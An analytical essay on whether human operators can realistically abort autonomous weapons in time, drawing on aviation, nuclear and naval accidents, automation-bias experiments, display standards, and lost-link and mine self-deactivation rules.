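On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to correct this about three seconds after it stopped, but only partly reversed it. After a second movement, which the captain fully countered, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim movements, which suggests that the switches were on again. Five seconds later,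 MCAS pushed the nose down once more before the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The Lion Air crew spent minutes correcting the aircraft's movements without removing their cause. Understanding the fault took much longer than reacting to it, partly because so many warnings competed for attention. The previous day's crew found the right switches on the same aircraft, which shows how much crews can differ and why the NRC wants to time all of them. The Ethiopian crew apparently did find the switches, but cutting the power didn't undo what MCAS had already done to the tail. Slow reflexes therefore don't explain either crash. An override that stops a machine without restoring a safe state may leave a person with too much to do.

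The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In a statement on the recommendations, the NTSB's chairman said that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

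Boeing changed the MCAS software before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. MCAS now compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree substantially. It activates only once each time the angle gets too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. They must also train for the fault in a simulator. The new design depends much less on pilots diagnosing the fault quickly, which is probably a better remedy than asking them to be faster.

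Certification has changed more slowly. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, can move the controls without a pilot's command. But when a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the recommendations made after the crashes, its twelve main topics still included pilot response time and assumptions about flight crews. GAMA (2023) made 15 recommendations of its own, including new design practices and possible updates to regulators' guidance.

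An army would repeat Boeing's mistake if it tested an abort button by showing an alert operator one obvious error. In combat, the jamming that disrupts a drone's navigation might also degrade its video and set off three other alarms.

### Three weapons, timed

The figures in the following illustrative cases are assumptions, apart from simple arithmetic on speed and distance, and don't describe any particular weapon. The "last useful moment" in the table already accounts for the time a weapon needs to turn away or destroy itself, so the time required doesn't include it.

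- A loitering munition dives 1,000 metres at 50 metres a second, which takes 20 seconds. The error is visible as soon as the dive begins.
- An interceptor and its target are 10 kilometres apart and closing at 1,300 metres a second, so they meet in just under 8 seconds. The error is visible at launch.
- A cruise missile has an hour's flight. News that the target has changed reaches the control centre after 20 minutes, and someone there checks for such news every ten minutes.

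| | Diving munition | Interceptor | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time left at the first sign of error | 20 s | 7.7 s | 40 min |
| Last useful moment before impact | 4 s | 1 s | 30 s |
| **Time available** | **16 s** | **6.7 s** | **39.5 min** |
| Notice | 3 s | 2 s | Up to 10 min |
| Understand and decide | 6 s | 3 s | 5 min |
| Send the command, including link delay | 2 s | 1 s | 1 min |
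| **Time required** | **11 s** | **6 s** | **16 min** |
| **Margin** | **5 s** | **0.7 s** | **23.5 min** |

The operator of the diving munition seems to have enough time only if the error is visible from the start. If a child walks into view 10 seconds into the dive, 6 seconds remain and the operator still needs 11. Under these assumptions, the operator can correct only errors that appear in the first 5 seconds, while the munition is at least 750 metres from the target. Doubling the time required, as the fire panel suggested, gives 22 seconds, which is longer than the whole dive.

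How late an abort can still work depends on what it makes the munition do. A munition flying at 50 metres a second and turning at about one g, the hardest turn its weight allows in level flight, moves only about 75 metres sideways in four seconds. That might be enough to avoid hitting a bus, but not a crowded market. Slowing the dive would help more than speeding up the operator's response. At 25 metres a second the same dive takes 40 seconds, though the munition is then easier to shoot down.

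The interceptor's margin of 0.7 seconds is too small to rely on. It disappears if the operator's attention lapses briefly or the first sign of the error comes a second after launch. The operator needs six seconds even when already watching that target and expecting to have to decide.

The crew has more time before launch. Suppose the target accounts for 300 of the 1,300 metres a second of closing speed, and the ship's radar detects it at 25 kilometres. The target takes 50 seconds to come within 10 kilometres, and the crew can use that time to check its identity and hold fire. A longer-range interceptor launched when the target is 70 kilometres away would also give the crew about 54 seconds after launch at the same closing speed, which might be enough to abort in flight if they have practised it.

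Of the three weapons, only the cruise missile still passes when the required time is doubled to 32 minutes. An army could remove most of the original required time. If someone watched continuously, noticing might take ten seconds instead of up to ten minutes. If that person could abort without asking a superior, the decision might also take seconds. Without these changes, news that arrives 15 minutes before impact could come too late, even though the missile is still far from its target. In the last minute of flight, a cruise missile's operator is in much the same position as the diving munition's operator.

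All three calculations start when the first usable sign reaches someone who can act on it. If a scout sees the bus arrive and takes four minutes to get a message through, those four minutes have passed before the calculation starts. A test can easily leave out this delay if the operator and the target are on the same range.

### One operator and ten munitions

The calculations also assume that each weapon has an operator's full attention. Suppose one person supervises ten diving munitions, and each needs 12 seconds of attention within the same minute. This is slightly more than in the table, because the operator has to switch between screens. All ten would take 120 seconds, so the operator can deal with at most five in that minute.

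The timing of the dives can make the result much worse. Each dive leaves 16 seconds, of which the signal takes one and the operator needs 12, so a munition can wait only three seconds for the operator's attention. If a new dive begins every six seconds, an operator who takes them in order finishes the first in time. By then the second has waited six seconds, and each later one waits longer, so the operator reaches all but the first too late. An operator who deliberately ignored every second munition could deal with five, but it would take a lot of discipline to leave a weapon diving unobserved to look at the next one.

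Having fewer weapons reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With only two, the operator is busy for just 24 seconds of the minute. But if both dives begin at random moments, there is about a 28 per cent chance that they start less than nine seconds apart, and the operator then gets to the second one too late:

1 − (51/60)² ≈ 0.28

Even if ten dives are spread at random over an hour, the chance that at least two begin that close together is about one in five. A weapon can therefore go unsupervised when it needs supervision, even if the operator's workload averages only two minutes an hour.

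Under the NRC's 2016 guidance on nuclear staffing, a minimum crew is acceptable only if it can complete the most demanding tasks under realistic conditions, including doing several things at once. Heavy workload makes performance "fragile", because a crew that is just keeping up cannot handle another complication. Too little work is also a problem, because people who only monitor a machine become inattentive. Assigning each operator enough weapons to stay comfortably busy may therefore prevent boredom but leave the operator with no spare capacity when something goes wrong.

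Under the NRC's fire guide, a person whom the plant relies on for manual actions during a fire can't also be in the fire brigade for that fire. By analogy, the person responsible for aborting a drone shouldn't also be preparing the next launch.

An army could let one operator supervise ten munitions by making each wait to dive until the operator has finished with the previous one. Ten dives would then take just over two minutes, and each would get the operator's full attention. But attackers often want their weapons to arrive together, to overwhelm the defences. For a simultaneous attack, the army would need about ten operators, or it would have to admit that the real decision is made before the dives begin.

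A single command that stops all ten munitions would also help, but only with errors they share. It would not protect a child who walks towards a drone's target when nobody is watching that drone.

The right limit on weapons per operator depends on the system, and would be better set through exercises in which several weapons need attention at once. It would be the largest number at which every crew still stops the wrong attacks in time. That might be ten for drones that circle until someone approves each target, and one for munitions that are already diving.

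### Which weapons leave enough time

When guns and missiles defend a ship or base at close range, a person can't reliably stop an interceptor after launch. The most important override is the power to hold fire beforehand or stop the next shot, and crews need early warning from other radars to use it well. An abort command on a missile with a seven-second flight adds very little human control.

Longer-range interceptors may leave a person close to a minute to abort, so an abort can be a real safeguard. But the army has to prove that it works with ordinary crews, misleading data and several targets at once, because the Patriot's record suggests that having an abort command is not enough.

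Loitering munitions leave an operator plenty of time while they search and very little once they dive, so a reviewer should treat the two phases separately. An operator with a working link and a manageable number of munitions can supervise the search. During the dive, aborting is at most a last resort for errors that appear early, so the final check of the target should come before the dive starts.

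Cruise missiles, slow drones and underwater vehicles on long journeys usually leave enough time for a person to notice a mistake, consult someone and intervene. When an army can't stop such a weapon, it is usually because there is no communication link, nobody is watching, or the person who learns of the problem can't reach the person able to stop the weapon, rather than because people think too slowly.

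## What the person must be shown

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators had more than two hours to shut off a leak, longer than any of the timed weapons would allow. They missed it partly because a light on the control panel made a valve that was stuck open look closed. Crews of warships and missile batteries have made similar mistakes in a minute or less, also with misleading or incomplete information.

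### The valve at Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the official inquiry, found that the indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

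About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the system. The operators soon reduced the flow because a gauge showed water rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and they had been trained not to let it fill. The gauge was probably accurate, but the reactor was losing water through the open valve. Falling pressure should have alerted them to the leak. They overrode a safety system that was working correctly, and about half the core melted.

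The control room made the leak harder to find. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even before the accident. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag had covered an indicator light for a valve in the emergency water supply. The commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause.

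The NRC responded with rules on displays. Under 10 CFR 50.34(f), certain applicants must provide a direct indication in the control room of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. They must also provide an "unambiguous indication" of inadequate core cooling and an automatic indication of any bypassed safety system. A separate console must bring together the plant's main safety measurements, show trends on demand and indicate when the plant is approaching a limit. The NRC imposed similar requirements on plants already running.

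### Alerts and controls in the cockpit

American aviation rules are more specific about how to get a person's attention. Section 25.1322 sorts cockpit alerts by urgency. A warning means the crew must know and act immediately, a caution means they must know immediately but can act later, and an advisory is for anything less urgent. Warnings must be red and cautions amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Crews must be able to understand the alerts even when several go off together, as they did on the 737 MAX. Designers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

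Section 25.1302 covers the equipment the crew uses. The manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is intended for. Information must be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task, and the crew must be able to reach and use the controls as quickly as the task demands. The crew must be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task.

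From these rules and the accident, one can extract four things that a person needs to know before overriding a machine:

- the machine's actual state, as opposed to the state someone has commanded;
- what the machine will do next if nobody steps in, and when;
- how sure the machine is, and whether any of the sensors it relies on have failed;
- what an independent source shows.

The regulations most directly support the demand that the person be shown the actual state. Neither cockpit rule mentions a machine's confidence, perhaps because most aircraft instruments measure things such as speed and height rather than identify objects. Air-defence crews constantly rely on systems that do identify objects.

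### The airliner that was climbing

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft.

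Early in the flight, a sailor checked the aircraft with the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query and reads the reply from an aircraft's transponder. The sailor got a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the equipment kept reading replies from the airport's range until someone changed the setting by hand. The airliner was sending only a civilian code, but the crew labelled it an F-14 and kept that label after one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight.

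The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before deciding to fire. When the anti-air warfare officer asked to engage it at 20 miles, the captain held off because the ship had detected no radar signals typical of a fighter. The captain was getting the aircraft's correct altitude until 6:53:45 GMT, when it was about 15 miles away. Then a sailor began calling out that it was descending. The captain ordered the ship to fire at 6:54:05, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet and climbing.

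The ship's four large screens could show an aircraft's course, speed and label, but not its altitude in real time. A small readout in front of the anti-air warfare officer did show the altitude, and the officer could have seen at a glance that the aircraft was climbing. The officer trusted the sailors and passed on their report without checking the readout.

Investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread contrary data as confirming it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about the old number, he was given correct information about the American jet. A screen that showed the altitude and its trend next to the aircraft's symbol would have guarded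 against either mistake.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and not answering radio calls. Crowe still recommended separating crucial information from the rest and examining a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Carlucci said the displays would change.

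An independent assessment was also available. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had concluded from the aircraft's steady climb and lack of fighter radar signals that it was an airliner. But he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information, so he didn't pass this on.

### An icon with no doubts

During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The computers had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon looks the same whether the classification is well supported or doubtful.

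The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the loss of the Tornado on March 23 found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft's IFF gave no reply, and the track met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

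In the second case, on April 2, the crew seem to have misunderstood what the machine would do next. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a headquarters officer, faced with an apparent ballistic missile, ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so two interceptors launched without further command. A clear warning on the display, such as "will fire when ready", might have prevented the launch.

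The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It was much more critical of the friendly fire. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Systems meant to share a picture of the airspace often failed to, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its operators faced about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended more operator control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

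According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The briefing also called for air-defence controllers to be able to talk directly to pilots. Crews therefore needed both a better display and a way to check it, though Hawley's experience with later crews suggests that neither helps much without training.

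### Two missiles from the Gettysburg

Two decades later, in the early hours of December 22, 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made much the same mistake. They shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived.

The ship had spent the evening defending the carrier group against Houthi drones and missiles. Link 16, the data network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's IFF was also faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over without knowing this, so the returning jets appeared on its screens as unknown contacts. People on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

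The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar problems. The crew therefore had few ways to check the identification.

Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT. At 11:25 a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The investigation found that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. The War Zone reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

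The second missile missed. The crew of another F/A-18 saw it turn towards them, lit their afterburners and watched its motor burn out. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and, according to Air Force Times, exploded in the water. The Washington Times wrote that it deactivated before impact, but none of these accounts says anyone on the ship aborted it. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

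Navy investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available, according to Task & Purpose. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning nobody on the cruiser challenged the error strongly enough. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

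Better training might have prevented the shootdown, but so might a display that showed whether the IFF system was working. A jet's failure to answer is grounds for suspicion only if the system works. If the jet appears as "unknown" either way, the operator can't tell whether to be suspicious. The Navy later found the IFF problem on other ships too, and a senior officer put the cost of correcting faults in the Aegis weapon system since the incident at more than $55 million.

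Such errors continue. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that an American pilot had to eject on December 4, 2026, because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". That finding is preliminary, and it is not yet known whether displays played a role.

### How readily people follow a machine

Accidents show that crews sometimes follow a wrong identification, but not how often. Experiments can measure the rate more directly by giving people advice the researchers know is wrong.

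The largest is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They first answered alone, and could then change their answer after seeing advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how well tested the adviser seemed and how hard the task was.

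People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore move army recruits from mild distrust to excessive trust. But the participants were members of the public at home, and their mistakes had no serious consequences.

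In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) made the stakes more vivid by showing 558 people images of civilians and of the destruction after a drone strike. Participants then picked out enemies in a simple drone simulation, and a robot agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first answers to about 50 per cent on their final ones.

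In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk to civilians. The cadets worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. The AI's recommendations influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI. This task is closer to a real operator's job than sorting pictures of aircraft, although cadets have much less experience than a missile crew.

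Expertise only partly protects people against bad advice from a machine. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got sound advice on every case, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three. Diagnostic accuracy averaged about 85 per cent in the first group and about 73 per cent in the second. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and had 75 minutes for the six cases, far longer than an operator would have for six diving munitions.

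None of these results gives a rate that applies to a particular weapon. The robot's advice was useless by design, so following it could only do harm on average, whereas a good targeting system would often be right when the operator was wrong. The experiments do show that an operator's agreement with the machine is weak evidence that a target is correct. That evidence would be stronger if the operator recorded a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, though this takes time that a crew under missile attack may not have.

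An older experiment suggests that displaying an automated system's current confidence can help operators judge when to recheck its output. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) put 30 flight instructors in a simulator with an automated aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Some knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change as conditions changed. Pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and were more willing to reverse an action that wasn't working.

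### What a weapon in flight can show

The operator of a weapon in flight might see an image from its seeker, a confidence score from its software, or a track on a map. The data figures in the table are rough assumptions for a small munition.

| Information | What it can show | What it can't show | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live seeker video | The object's shape and movement, and people or vehicles entering the view | Anyone inside a vehicle or outside the frame | 1–2 megabits a second, compressed |
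| One still picture | Which object the weapon has selected | Anything that has changed since | About 0.3 megabits |
| Confidence score | How well the object matches what the software has learned | Whether striking it is lawful | A few bits |
| Map track | The weapon's estimated position and direction | What is at the target now | A few hundred bits per update |

Video seems the most informative, but the picture may become clear too late. A rule of thumb from the American engineer John Johnson's research in the 1950s is that an observer needs about 8 pixels across an object to have an even chance of recognising its general type, and about 13 to identify it more exactly. Suppose the diving munition from the timed examples has an infrared camera with a 10-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide. At 1,000 metres, each pixel covers about 27 centimetres, so a truck 2.5 metres high would span about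 9 pixels vertically, which is perhaps enough to distinguish it from a tank.

The operator could identify the truck more exactly only when the munition was about 700 metres away. But under the earlier assumptions, the operator can stop it only if the error is visible at 750 metres or more. A person half a metre wide could be identified only at about 140 metres, less than three seconds before impact. By the time the operator can tell that someone is carrying a stretcher rather than a rifle, it may be too late to abort.

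Zooming in would help, but it narrows the view. With a 5-degree lens, the operator could identify the truck at about 1,400 metres but, at 1,000 metres, would see a strip 87 metres wide instead of 175, so a bus approaching from the side would come into view later. The better solution is probably to zoom in on the target while the munition is still circling, then widen the view before it dives.

Uncompressed video from the same camera would take almost 80 megabits a second at 30 frames a second, so a munition has to discard most of the data before transmitting. Compression tends to blur small details, which may be the ones that matter. Ten munitions sending compressed video could need 10 to 20 megabits a second in total. A slow satellite link carrying 2,400 bits a second could update a map track every second but would take more than two minutes to send one still picture, so the munition would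 have to send the picture well before the dive.

A confidence score needs almost no bandwidth, but operators can easily misread it. The figures from the 2003 war show why. Imagine software that correctly flags 99 per cent of enemy missiles and wrongly flags only one friendly flight in 1,000. With 9 enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it would flag about 9 missiles and 41 friendly aircraft:

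9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18 per cent

So an alert from apparently excellent software would be right less than one time in five. A score is useful only if it reflects how common real targets are in that place and testers have checked that, for example, about nine in ten objects scored at 90 per cent are what the software reports. An enemy's decoy may still score very highly because its makers designed it to resemble a real target.

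The screen should show the age of each position on the map, because a munition flying at 50 metres a second moves 100 metres in two seconds. The position usually comes from the weapon's own navigation, which an enemy may be jamming or deceiving, so the map can show the munition over the approved area when it is somewhere else. A radar or a second drone could check the position independently.

The lesson of the valve light applies most directly to the abort button. A button that lights up when pressed shows only that the console has sent a command. The screen should distinguish between "sent", "received" and "turning away", with the last based on the weapon's measured movement. Self-destruction is harder to show, because the weapon goes silent, just as it would if the link had failed. It could send a final message before detonating, but only another sensor could confirm that it had been destroyed.

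All this information would overwhelm an operator if it appeared at once. During the dive, the most useful display might show the picture, the time left to abort, and a warning if any sensor or link is unreliable. The rest could be available on request, as trends are on a reactor's safety console.

### A standard that reviewers can test

American weapons policy requires much of this, but only in general terms. The interface clause in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum age for the data and no minimum share of wrong targets that operators must catch. It doesn't specifically require the display to show the weapon's confidence level or include an independent source. A light that confirmed only that the console had sent an abort command could arguably satisfy the clause's requirement for transparent feedback.

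A separate military design standard, MIL-STD-1472, does contain many figures, for things such as character size and control spacing, which help to make a screen legible. But an operator may not look at a legible display, as happened on the Vincennes, where the altitude readout was legible and the officer in front of it didn't look at it.

The cockpit rules also rely on words such as "clear" and "unambiguous". The main difference is that a manufacturer has to show an outside regulator that trained crews can do the job with the equipment, and the regulator can refuse to certify it. The Pentagon's reviewers could apply similar pressure if the directive set requirements they could measure.

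Reviewers could, for example, run exercises with hidden false targets and require crews to stop at least 90 per cent of wrong engagements in time. Crews would use the real display and a link as poor as the one expected in combat, and some of the false targets would involve a failed sensor or a stale track. If crews stopped all of 29 independent wrong engagements, reviewers could be about 95 per cent confident that the crews met the standard under those conditions, because crews who stopped only 90 per cent would stop all 29 less than one time in 20 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Reviewers would also have to count the correct engagements that crews stopped by mistake, since a crew that aborted everything would otherwise pass.

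## What a weapon should do when nobody can reach it

A crew that catches every false target in an exercise still can't stop a real weapon if the command link is down. The weapon then follows its lost-link behaviour, which its designers and commander have programmed in advance. Aviation regulators make drone operators set this behaviour before take-off, and treaties have set comparable rules for some mines since 1907. Both sets of rules are useful models for weapons, but a civil drone rarely faces an enemy who gains by cutting the link.

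### What a civil drone does when the link drops

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the international standards for large remotely piloted aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025), a national standard meant to conform to ICAO's, requires an aircraft that loses the link to its pilot to be able to follow "a pre-programmed and predictable flight profile". Before the flight, the operator must ensure that the aircraft will follow the lost-link procedures in the international rules of the air or those the country has published. Where aircraft have to carry transponders, it must also transmit the code 7400, which signals to controllers that nobody is steering it.

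The pilot must declare the link lost if they judge the connection too poor to manage the flight safely and in time, even if it hasn't failed completely. Nobody may take off with a link that poor. The pilot must also have some means of anticipating interruptions, and the operator's manual must explain how to keep them short.

The plan can be to continue, return or land. Makers of small consumer drones often let the owner choose between hovering, landing and flying home. A larger aircraft might circle at a set point while its crew tries to reconnect, then fly to a chosen runway. Even a safe landing can cause disruption if someone has to tow the aircraft off the runway, and ICAO workshop slides from June 2025 include the question of how to weigh that disruption against safety. If the aircraft can't reach a runway, the Fijian standard puts the safety of people on the ground ahead of recovering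 the aircraft.

Predictability matters more than which of these plans the operator picks, because controllers can move other traffic out of the way only if they know where the drone is going. These plans can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning as programmed, and it flew 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control from another ground station. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost contact with a Reaper, a drone that carries missiles and bombs, over Afghanistan. It flew on towards the border with Tajikistan until an American fighter shot out its engine.

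### Standards that keep slipping

ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply from November 26, 2026. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* gives that date for the operating rules, and ICAO's *Aeronautical Telecommunications* (2021) gives it for the rules on command links. But Diotalevi (2025), who represents air traffic controllers on ICAO's panel for these aircraft, reported that ICAO had decided to postpone the standards to November 2028.

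Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, wrote in April that ICAO's technical commission had recommended a second delay, to November 2030, for the operating rules. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) supported a postponement, which would align those rules with the rest of the package. ICAO's *Order of Business for the Fourth Meeting* (2026) put the amendment on the governing council's agenda for March 27, but Diotalevi still called the new date a proposal a month later. With or without the second delay, the operating rules will probably not apply before late 2028. A country can adopt similar rules earlier, as Fiji has.

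American rules are also changing. Part 107 of the aviation regulations, which covers most commercial drones, requires the remote pilot to ensure that the aircraft will pose no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says that most of these drones need an individual waiver to fly farther than the pilot or an observer can see. The proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers with standing rules. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, operators would have to assess hazards before each flight and ensure reliable communications coverage, particularly for handling a lost link.

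The final Part 108 rule has been under White House review since July 10, and the FAA is legally required to issue it by December 7, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA had not issued it by December 3. Existing US law already makes the pilot responsible for what a drone does without a link, but leaves the pilot to decide what it should do.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

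States agreed on lost-contact rules for weapons long before drones existed. Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted through Chinese waters, and China's delegation told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people. The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them.

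Under the convention, an unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. This limit let a fleeing warship drop mines in its pursuer's path without leaving them live for fishing boats that came later. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target.

The torpedo rule may be the most useful of these for modern weapons. It lets a torpedo finish the attack the crew fired it for, but not wait in the water for another ship. A drone following the same rule would dive at the truck its operator chose and, if it missed, disarm itself instead of looking for a second truck. The rule is also technically easy to meet. The US Navy's legal handbook notes that all the navy's torpedoes sink to the bottom and become harmless at the end of their run.

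The mine rules have worked less well. The convention applies to a war only if every state fighting in it is a party, and Russia never joined. For mines that stay on their anchors, it requires only that states do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, old-fashioned anchored mines broke loose and drifted across the Black Sea to Türkiye and Romania. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Navy divers disarmed several of the mines, and in September another exploded against a Romanian minesweeper that was trying to neutralize it. The mines evidently had no working mechanism of the kind the convention had called for 115 years earlier.

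### Ten thousand mines

The CCW's Amended Protocol II of 1996 set failure limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, rockets or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation mechanism, so that with both mechanisms no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

For an army that scatters 10,000 mines, the limits are:

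- after 30 days: 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 mines that have not destroyed themselves
- after 120 days: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mines that still work

If the self-destruct mechanism just meets its limit, the backup has to work on 99 per cent of the mines that fail to self-destruct (0.001 ÷ 0.10 = 0.01). If the backup failed on 5 per cent of the 1,000 mines instead of 1 per cent, 50 would still be live. A manufacturer can use a less reliable backup if its self-destruct mechanism does better than the limit.

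Even after 120 days, a farmer may return to find up to 1,000 intact mines and can't tell the ten live ones from the 990 dead ones. Deminers have to treat them all as live. Between day 30 and day 120, the backup may not yet have disarmed any of them.

Field results have often been worse than the makers' figures. In a 2002 report, the GAO found that American forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon expected at most one in 10,000, or about 12 in total, to fail. A contractor clearing one part of Kuwait found almost 2,000. That was about 1.7 per cent of all the mines used, still far below the 10 per cent that the protocol later allowed. Some of the mines found may also have been unable to explode when someone stepped on them.

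The Israeli M85, a bomblet that artillery shells scatter, had a similar record. Tests had suggested that about 1 per cent would fail to explode or self-destruct. In 2007 Norwegian People's Aid and other researchers estimated from clearance work in southern Lebanon that the failure rate there was around 10 per cent. A mechanism that works on a test range can fail because of soft ground, vegetation or rough handling.

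Outsiders can rarely check compliance. One version of the PFM-1 "petal" mine, a Soviet design that has turned up in Ukraine since 2022, self-destructs within about 40 hours, and another never does. A letter on the plastic body distinguishes them. The protocol also let states delay compliance for older stocks by up to nine years, and China, Pakistan and Russia did. More than 160 states went further and joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines with or without self-destruction, although Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left it by February 2026.

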